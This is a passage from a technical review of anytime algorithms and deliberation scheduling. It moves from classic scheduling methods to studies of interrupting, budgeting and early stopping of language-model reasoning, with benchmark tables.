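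Dean and Boddy's algorithm avoids this mistake by working backwards from the last deadline. It divides time into small slices and gives each slice to the problem with the steepest profile among those whose deadlines fall at or after the end of that slice. In the example, the second problem receives the last 5 units because the first problem's deadline comes before them. This lowers the second problem's slope to 0.08, so the first problem gets all of the initial unit, and the total rises to 2.47. Smaller slices bring the result closer to the optimum. If a new event becomes known, the algorithm calculates a new schedule.

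The algorithm relies on diminishing returns. Without them, a slice of time that adds nothing by itself may be necessary for a large gain later. Shperberg, Coles and colleagues (2019), in *Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire*, give the example of two partial plans that both expire in six minutes and each need five more minutes of work. Dividing the time equally between them completes neither. Without diminishing returns, deliberation scheduling is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly.

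Dean and Boddy also assumed that events happen when predicted, that predicting them takes a fixed time, and that each type of event has its own decision procedure. They assumed that switching between procedures and carrying out the chosen reaction use no time or other resources. They thought many of these assumptions could be relaxed, but had more trouble with the assumption that total utility is the sum of the separate utilities. For example, if grasping one object leaves a robot unable to reach the next, the value of thinking about one reaction depends on what the system decides about the other.

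### Components that feed one another

Dependence is unavoidable when one component's output is another's input, as in a system that diagnoses a fault and then plans a repair. The repair planner needs a conditional performance profile, which gives the quality of its output for each combination of input quality and running time. Suppose the diagnosis is correct with probability 1 − e^(−x) after x units of time, and a repair based on a correct diagnosis succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−y/2) after y units. A repair based on a wrong diagnosis always fails, so the chance of success is the product of the two probabilities. With 6 units available, the best split is about 2.4 for diagnosis and 3.6 for repair, which gives a 75.9% chance of success. The split of 2 and 4 that suited the independent problems would give 74.8%, and an equal split would give 73.8%.

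*Solving Time-Dependent Planning Problems* (Boddy and Dean, 1989) describes a more complex case, in which a robot courier must choose the order of its deliveries and then plan a path for each leg. In the paper's simulated grid, where obstacles occupied a fifth of the squares, travelling without a planned path took about three times as long as following one. If the robot moves one square per second, planning the path for a 30-square leg therefore saves about 60 seconds of travel. If the planning takes 30 seconds, it is worthwhile even if the robot stands still to do it, and it adds no delay if the robot does it during an earlier leg.

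Boddy and Dean first scheduled path planning for a fixed order of deliveries, working backwards from the last leg. They then added time at the beginning to improve the order, choosing the amount that minimised the sum of this planning time and the expected time to complete the deliveries. Since their profile for tour improvement predicted only the total length of the tour, they had to assume all its legs would be equally long.

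Larger systems have many more possible allocations. For example, 20 units of time can be divided among ten components in about 10 million ways. If the components form a chain, local optimisation avoids checking most of these. It finds the best split between the first two components for every total from 0 to 20, records the results as the profile of a single combined component, then combines that with the third, and so on. The whole chain requires about 2,000 comparisons. In his 1996 survey, Zilberstein reported that local optimisation gives the best overall allocation when each component's output is used by at most one other component and better input never leads to worse output.

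The method fails when several components share a result. If a repair planner and a program that orders spare parts both use the same diagnosis, each might need a different amount of diagnosis time, although the diagnosis runs only once. The system can't combine the diagnosis with one of these components without affecting the other. In general, allocating the time resembles packing a knapsack in which some items are useless without others, and the problem is NP-complete. Designers of such systems may have to settle for a good allocation instead of the best one.

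### Profiles that do not fit the instance

All these methods depend on profiles, which can be slow to compile and inaccurate. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein pointed out in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* (2018) that compiling a profile often means solving more than a thousand instances to completion. Any change to the algorithm, the problem or the computer requires a new profile. Even a good profile describes a population of instances, and the current instance may be unusual.

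Their alternative uses only the current run. Every tenth of a second, the system records the quality of the answer, fits a curve to all the values so far and extends it. It stops when no point on the projected curve has a higher utility than the present answer. They compared this method with Hansen and Zilberstein's offline monitoring policy on traveling salesman problems of 50 to 90 cities, using 50 instances of each size. Online prediction lost between 1.1% and 1.6% of the best achievable utility, and the offline policy lost between 1.8% and 3.7%. The myopic versions did much worse, with losses of 14% to 37% for online prediction and 34% to 57% for the offline policy, because tours often stop improving for a while and then improve again.

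The advantage was larger for a simulated robot that had to balance planning time against the risk of collision. On three maps, online prediction achieved average utilities of 88, 88 and 87, compared with 79, 56 and 71 for the offline policy. Here even the myopic version of online prediction beat the full offline policy. These results are consistent with Hansen and Zilberstein's proof, which assumes an exact profile. In these experiments, instances varied widely, and the profile grouped quality and time into a few levels.

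Online prediction has its own weakness, since it cannot foresee a sudden jump in solution quality. The curves in these experiments all assumed diminishing returns, and no curve fitted to ten seconds of zero quality will predict a jump to 100. The only evidence that waiting is worthwhile comes from earlier instances.

A system can gain that experience through reinforcement learning, without compiling a profile first. In *Monitoring Tasks with Deadlines*, Hansen and Cohen (1992) showed that a system with no model of its task could learn a monitoring rule by trial and error. Svegliato, Sharma and Zilberstein later applied the idea to anytime algorithms in *A Model-Free Approach to Meta-Level Control of Anytime Planning*. After each step, the learner uses the current quality and time to choose whether to continue. Its reward is the change in utility at that step, so the rewards add up to the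 total change in utility over the run.

They trained several learners on 5,000 instances of each problem and compared them with a dynamic-programming policy based on 2,000 fully solved instances. The table gives the range of average losses, as a percentage of utility, over 100 test instances of each problem. One kind of learner stores a separate learned value for each combination of quality and time, and the other fits a smooth function (a Fourier series).

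| Problem | Offline policy | Learner with separate values | Learner with smooth function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesman tours | 9.0–15.3 | 8.6–26.4 | 2.3–6.8 |
| Job-shop scheduling | 2.5–5.5 | 14.4–18.3 | 1.4–2.8 |
| Assigning facilities to sites | 4.3–7.1 | 3.4–4.4 | 0.4–1.2 |
| Robot path planning | 10.6–12.0 | 3.6–6.7 | 2.3–3.4 |

The smooth function lets the learner apply what it has found in one situation to similar ones, and that seems to matter more than learning itself. On job-shop problems, the learners without it did far worse than the offline policy. When the number of cities in the salesman problem changed, the smooth learners adapted within 1,000 instances. But learning takes a lot of experience, and the initial policy chooses at random between stopping and continuing, so early runs may go badly. The experiment also did not include online prediction, which needs no training.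 The offline policy's losses on salesman tours were much larger in the second study, which suggests that the losses in the two studies aren't directly comparable.

### Building the utility function into the search

An external monitor can stop a search at the right moment but cannot guide it. Ruml and Do argued in *Best-first Utility-guided Search* that this limits anytime search however good the monitor is. A search that doesn't weigh time against solution quality may spend time on many poor solutions, or pursue an excellent one when a mediocre one would have been enough.

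Their algorithm, BUGSY, takes the user's trade-off between solution cost and time as an input. For each open point, it estimates the cost of a solution beyond that point and the time needed to find it, then explores the point with the highest estimated utility. Suppose one point seems to lead to a path of cost 40 after 1 more second of search, and another to a path of cost 30 after 4 seconds. If a second is worth 2 units of path cost, the totals are 42 and 38, so BUGSY pursues the lower-cost path. If a second is worth 5 units, the totals are 45 and 50, so it pursues the path it expects to find sooner. Burns, Ruml and Do (2013) show in *Heuristic Search When Time Matters* that such a linear trade-off is natural when solution cost is the time needed to carry out a plan. Weighting that time equally with search time minimises the total time until the goal is achieved.

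Ruml and Do compared BUGSY with A*, ARA* and Hansen and Zhou's Anytime A*. They gave the two anytime algorithms an unrealistic advantage by choosing the best stopping time for each run after seeing its results. On grid maps with 40% of the cells blocked and 50 milliseconds of search counted as equal to one step of path length, BUGSY scored 97 on a scale from 0 to 100. A* scored 65, Anytime A* 54 and ARA* 25. BUGSY also did well on protein sequence alignment, where the margins were often smaller.

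On planning problems, BUGSY won clearly when time was weighted heavily, but it could lose when time mattered less. On a satellite-scheduling problem where 50 milliseconds counted as much as one unit of plan length, it scored 59 and ARA* scored 100. BUGSY's estimates can be wrong, and it returns the first complete solution it selects. It has nothing to return before then, so it suits problems where the value of time is known much better than problems with an unpredictable deadline.

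### The cost of deciding how long to decide

Calculating how long to compute also takes time. One solution is to do this work in advance, as Hansen and Zilberstein do by storing their policy in a table that the program looks up during the run. However, Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein found that preparing the profile and policy could take hours even for modestly sized traveling salesman problems. Another solution is to use a rule so simple that the time it takes hardly matters.

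Shperberg and colleagues compared an optimal policy with a greedy rule for planning when plans can expire, such as a plan to catch a particular bus. The planner divides its time among several computations, each of which might produce a valid plan before an uncertain deadline, to maximize the chance that at least one succeeds. In one test with two computations, the optimal policy succeeded in 68% of trials but took 147 seconds to compute and run over the whole test. The greedy rule, which repeatedly gives the next unit of time to the computation with the best prospects per unit of time, succeeded in 61% and took 0.07 seconds. With more computations, calculating the optimal policy soon required too much memory.

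An even faster method can do better when its assumptions hold. Shperberg and colleagues also tested a version of the backward scheduling algorithm. With 100 computations, known deadlines and diminishing returns, it succeeded in 99% of trials and took 0.01 seconds, compared with 81% and 0.74 seconds for the greedy rule. But with uncertain deadlines, its average success rate across all the tests fell to 41%, the same as choosing computations at random, while the greedy rule averaged 73%.

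## Inference-time compute in language models

Language models raise the same question of when to stop. A trained model usually gives better answers when it uses more computation on a query. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) lists three ways to use this inference-time compute. The model can write a longer reasoning trace, which is the intermediate text before its final answer. It can answer the same query many times and return the most common answer. It can also search by writing several partial solutions and extending the most promising ones. Research on language models as anytime algorithms mostly concerns reasoning traces, whose length researchers measure in tokens, which are small units of text.

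A thinking budget limits the number of tokens in a reasoning trace. A budget fixed beforehand resembles a contract only if the model receives the number and can plan for it. The software interrupts the model if it instead cuts the trace at the limit, inserts the marker that ends the reasoning and lets the model write its answer.

A language model is an anytime algorithm only if its answers improve with more time and an answer is available whenever the user stops it. The methods for choosing when to stop also need a way to tell which of two answers is better and to predict the gain from further reasoning.

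### What came from the older theory

Some of this research explicitly builds on the older work on anytime algorithms. In *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) cite Dean and Boddy for the idea behind AnytimeReasoner, a method of training a model to answer well wherever its reasoning stops. They also place it in a line of work on anytime prediction, in which machine learning researchers trained predictors to give good answers at any moment. SpeedBoost (Grubb and Bagnell, 2012) combines weak predictors, adding at each step the one that brings the most improvement per unit of computation. Karayev and colleagues (2012) used reinforcement learning to choose which object detector to run next on an image, maximising the area under the curve of precision against time. Hu and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks that make intermediate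 predictions, weighting each prediction in the training objective.

Qi and colleagues say they build on these ideas. They describe one version of their objective as a discrete counterpart of Karayev's area, and note that two of their ways of weighting budgets parallel schemes that Hu and colleagues studied.

Some methods for training and testing reasoning models have a documented link to the 1988 paper, but that doesn't show that the older theory led to the models themselves. Qi and colleagues credit OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 with showing the value of long reasoning traces, and they note that the usual training for such models does not guarantee good answers when the reasoning is interrupted. The models may still behave like anytime algorithms, but researchers have to test whether they do.

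### Stopping a model partway

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) tested how well models answer when their reasoning is cut short. Their main experiments used three open models (Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2) on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH-500 and the harder AIME) and programming (LiveCodeBench). For each problem, they let the model finish, then cut its reasoning trace at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length and made the model answer from the part that remained.

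When Wu and colleagues cut a model's reasoning trace later, its accuracy was generally higher, and they concluded that the models behave almost like anytime algorithms. There were small exceptions, such as Magistral doing slightly better on programming problems when they cut its trace late than when they let it finish.

Unlike the tour-shortening algorithm, which has a complete tour stored when it is interrupted, a language model must still write its answer after its reasoning stops. On AIME and LiveCodeBench, interrupting the reasoning early sometimes made the final answer up to ten times as long as usual, because the models continued reasoning inside the answer. In programs, this reasoning often appeared as code comments. A user may therefore miss a deadline, and a plot of accuracy against reasoning tokens understates the computation used. In mathematics, requiring an immediate answer in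 a fixed format shortened the answers but lowered accuracy. The same requirement made little difference in programming.

How often reasoning continues into the answer after a forced stop varies by model. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, searched answers given after forced stops for reasoning markers and words such as "wait" and "hmm". After early stops, they found them in nearly half of the answers from Qwen3.5-4B and almost none from gpt-oss-20b. A word search can misclassify answers, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

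Wu and colleagues also tried asking the models to hurry, without forcing them to stop. Accuracy barely changed on easy problems but fell by up to 30% on AIME and LiveCodeBench, largely because models sometimes ended their reasoning within a few tokens of the request. The paper also reports a drop of up to 60%, but that came from a separate experiment in which the problem changed while the model was reasoning.

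All these results come from open models. Wu and colleagues could not run the same test on closed commercial models, whose interfaces don't let users interrupt the reasoning.

### When more reasoning makes the answer worse

Wu and colleagues' curves are averages, and an average can rise while some answers get worse. Nguyen and colleagues checked for this by stopping traces at random points and generating eight answers at each. Because a model's answers vary by chance, some later points will look worse than earlier ones even if more reasoning never hurts. They therefore fitted the best curve that never falls and calculated how large the drops would be from chance alone. The observed drops were larger than that, by a fairly small 1.2 percentage points on average and by 3.6 points for gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

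How often gpt-oss-20b gave wrong answers after it had already given a correct one depended on the task. Its later answers were wrong 0.8% of the time on the 2026 AIME problems, but 13.3% of the time on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen3 solved 58.3% of AIME 2025 problems when it reasoned at full length, but would have solved 91.7% if its reasoning had stopped at the first point where it would give the correct answer if made to answer. Finding that point requires the answer key, and a model that wavers between several candidate answers gets full credit even if the right one comes up only once. The 91.7% is better read as an upper limit on what perfect stopping could achieve with those reasoning traces.

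Average accuracy can fall too. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a common pattern in which accuracy rises with reasoning length, peaks and then declines. *When More Thinking Hurts* reports that overthinking starts at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. Some of this evidence is weak, because hard problems tend to produce both long traces and wrong answers. Cutting the same trace at several lengths controls for difficulty.

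Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on travel planning, AIME and GPQA in *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data*. With ordinary prompting, GPT-oss-120B averaged 43.9% on AIME across budgets from 200 to 1,600 tokens but scored only 32.0% at the largest budget, so it must have scored higher at some smaller budget.

Their summary measure, the Anytime Index, hides such falls because it replaces the score at each budget with the best score so far. The index is the area under the resulting curve of quality against budget, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A real system could match that curve only if it could detect where its answers peak and saved the answer from that point.

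Zhang and colleagues also tried to improve early answers by changing the prompt. They generated many traces for a few example problems, cut them at each budget, and showed the model pairs of good and bad reasoning of equal length. Averaged over the three tasks, GPT-oss-120B's score at the largest budget rose from 37.7 to 62.6. Showing only the good examples gave 53.7, so including the bad ones seems to help. Other models gained less, and on AIME the index for GPT-4.1 fell from 7.2 to 5.2.

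### Training for every budget

In principle, extra reasoning need not lower accuracy. A 4,000-token trace begins with the same 2,000 tokens that an earlier interruption would have left, so the step that extracts an answer could ignore the rest. Qi and colleagues use this argument to show that expected accuracy never falls with a larger budget, provided the extraction step is optimal. The answer from an individual trace can still get worse unless the step always picks the best answer in the text, which is the old remedy of keeping the best answer so far. A real model may instead adopt its latest conclusion.

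AnytimeReasoner therefore trains both the reasoning and the extraction step. Standard training rewards only the answer after the full trace. AnytimeReasoner cuts each trace at several budgets, asks for an answer at each, and uses the weighted average

P₁r₁ + P₂r₂ + … + Pₘrₘ,

where rⱼ is the average reward for answers at budget j and Pⱼ is the weight of that budget. Take four equally weighted budgets of 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. A trace that yields the right answer from 4,000 tokens onwards earns 0.75, and one that gets there only at 8,000 earns 0.25. Standard training would give both traces a reward of 1.

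Qi and colleagues compared their method, AnytimeReasoner, with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that samples several attempts at each question and reinforces those that beat the group's average. AnytimeReasoner also compares each trace's reward at later budgets with its rewards at earlier ones, which makes the training signal less noisy. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 40,315 mathematics problems, with eight traces per question and four short answers at each of the four budgets. The extra answers added less than 10% to the training time. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

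| Training | At 8,000 tokens | Average over 32 budgets |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 45.6% | 39.8% |
| GRPO | 50.7% | 43.0% |
| AnytimeReasoner, full budget only | 52.7% | 44.9% |
| AnytimeReasoner, equal weights | 52.5% | 46.0% |

The third row shows a version that rewards the reasoning only at the full budget, as GRPO does, but keeps the less noisy signal and the separate training of the extraction step. This version accounts for 1.9 of the 3.0 points gained over GRPO in the last column. Averaging the reward over budgets adds the other 1.1 points but lowers accuracy at the full budget by 0.2 points. So most of the improvement comes from better training in general, and a smaller part from preparing the model for interruptions. On a model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy averaged over budgets improved by up to 5 points, while final accuracy was too variable for a clear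 comparison.

AnytimeReasoner never receives its budget, so it is an interruptible algorithm. BACR, the method in *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (Rahman, Karim and colleagues, 2026), is closer to a contract algorithm. It gives the model its budget as an input, so the model can learn to reason differently when the budget is small. During training, BACR shortens the budgets for kinds of problems the model already solves and allows larger budgets for harder ones. It also deducts reward when extra tokens turn a right answer into a wrong one. Rahman and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 7,500 problems and tested it on the MATH benchmark.

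| Budget in tokens | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 44.2% | 53.6% | 62.4% | 68.7% |
| AnytimeReasoner | 48.6% | 58.2% | 66.3% | 70.1% |
| BACR | 52.7% | 61.5% | 68.9% | 71.8% |

BACR leads throughout, with the largest margins at small budgets. Rahman and colleagues overstate the result in places. They write that BACR at 1,024 tokens surpasses GRPO at 2,048, although BACR scores 61.5% and GRPO 62.4%. Their headline gain of 8.3 points amounts to solving two more of 24 AIME problems.

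The advantage also depends on knowing the deadline. Suppose the user may interrupt at any time, and the system runs BACR on the doubling schedule with budgets of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and so on. After 2,048 tokens it has completed the runs of 512 and 1,024, so its accuracy is 61.5%. AnytimeReasoner, interrupted at the same moment, reaches 66.3%. After 4,096 tokens the figures are 68.9% and 70.1%. (This ignores the tokens in the answers, and it assumes that every run uses its whole budget. Runs that finish early would narrow the gap.)

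### Knowing which answer to keep

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, give an example that shows how hard it is to recognise a better answer. They told Qwen3-32B that Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162, and asked for Allen's age in ten years. The right answer is 99 + 10 = 109. When they interrupted the reasoning at increasing lengths, the model gave these answers:

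| Reasoning tokens | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

A rule that stops when two consecutive answers agree would have stopped after 128 tokens with the answer 99, which is Allen's age now. Requiring three matching answers in a row would have worked here, but it would have used 512 more tokens of reasoning after the right answer first appeared. One cannot tell from the answers alone that 109 is better than 99.

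Some tasks provide a direct measure of answer quality. In Zhang and colleagues' travel-planning task, a program checks what fraction of the traveller's constraints an itinerary meets, so a system could keep the best itinerary found so far. For most questions, a system must rely on indirect signs such as the model's confidence, agreement between successive answers, or patterns in its internal activity.

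Nguyen and colleagues compared ten stopping rules that use such signs. The table shows gpt-oss-20b's accuracy with two of them. DEER stops when the model is confident in a trial answer, and TERMINATOR uses a trained predictor that reads the model's internal activity. "Best budget in hindsight" means the smallest tested budget that gives a correct answer, chosen for each question using the answer key.

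| | Mathematics and science | Programming | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 38.1% | 38.5% | 53.6% |
| Full reasoning | 82.4% | 51.0% | 61.1% |
| Best budget in hindsight | 89.4% | 62.4% | 70.3% |
| DEER | 77.3% | 52.8% | 59.4% |
| TERMINATOR | 45.0% | 41.0% | 54.9% |

A perfect stopping rule would use fewer tokens than full reasoning and be more accurate. The actual rules mostly trade accuracy for fewer tokens, and their most common failure is stopping too early. Nguyen and colleagues' result for TERMINATOR is surprising because *TERMINATOR* (2026) reports that the method more than halves response time. They had to retrain it for their models, which may explain part of the difference.

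*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) describes a more successful rule, PUMA, which detects reasoning steps that add nothing new. It scored 79.9% on mathematics and science in the same comparison. A model trained on traces cut at PUMA's stopping points also scored 12.8 percentage points higher on average than one trained on traces cut at fixed positions.

Monitoring also uses tokens. In the question about Allen's age, each trial answer took four or five tokens. A program takes about 600, so repeated trials can cancel the savings. For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues excluded the rules that need complete trial answers from their main programming comparison.

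### Predicting the gain

A scheduler can't use Wu and colleagues' main curves as performance profiles, because the curves measure time as a fraction of the full trace, whose length is unknown until the model finishes. Cutting traces after fixed numbers of tokens gave similar trends in their experiments, so a usable profile is possible, but it describes an average over problems that may need very different amounts of reasoning.

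Dong and colleagues examined how well an operator can predict the loss from stopping early. They counted a question as lost if the model answered it correctly with full reasoning but not when stopped early. They used a sample of questions with known answers to select a stopping rule that, at a chosen confidence level, loses no more than a set share of all questions, such as 5%. They applied this method to both a learned rule and a single token budget for every question.

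Across 15 combinations of model and task, the fixed budget saved 20.5% of tokens on average and the learned rule saved 22.7%. Monitoring the reasoning as it happens therefore gained very little on average, but the results varied widely. With Qwen3-32B on GSM8K, the learned rule saved 50.6% and the fixed budget 33.6%. On the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, the learned rule saved 14.3 percentage points less than the fixed budget.

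The prediction holds only for questions like those in the sample. When Dong and colleagues applied stopping policies chosen on one benchmark to another, 18 of 44 pairings lost more than the permitted 5%. Choosing the policy again with questions from the new benchmark fixed the problem every time. Performance profiles for older anytime algorithms have the same limitation.

Commercial interfaces add further uncertainty because users often can't set the exact length of the reasoning. They can only request a thinking budget or choose an effort level, such as the "high" setting that Wu and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues used for gpt-oss-20b. Even a numerical budget controls the length less directly than the interface suggests, according to *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), whose experiments therefore recorded the tokens that models actually used. To plan with such a model, an operator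 has to measure how many tokens each setting uses and how accuracy changes with tokens.
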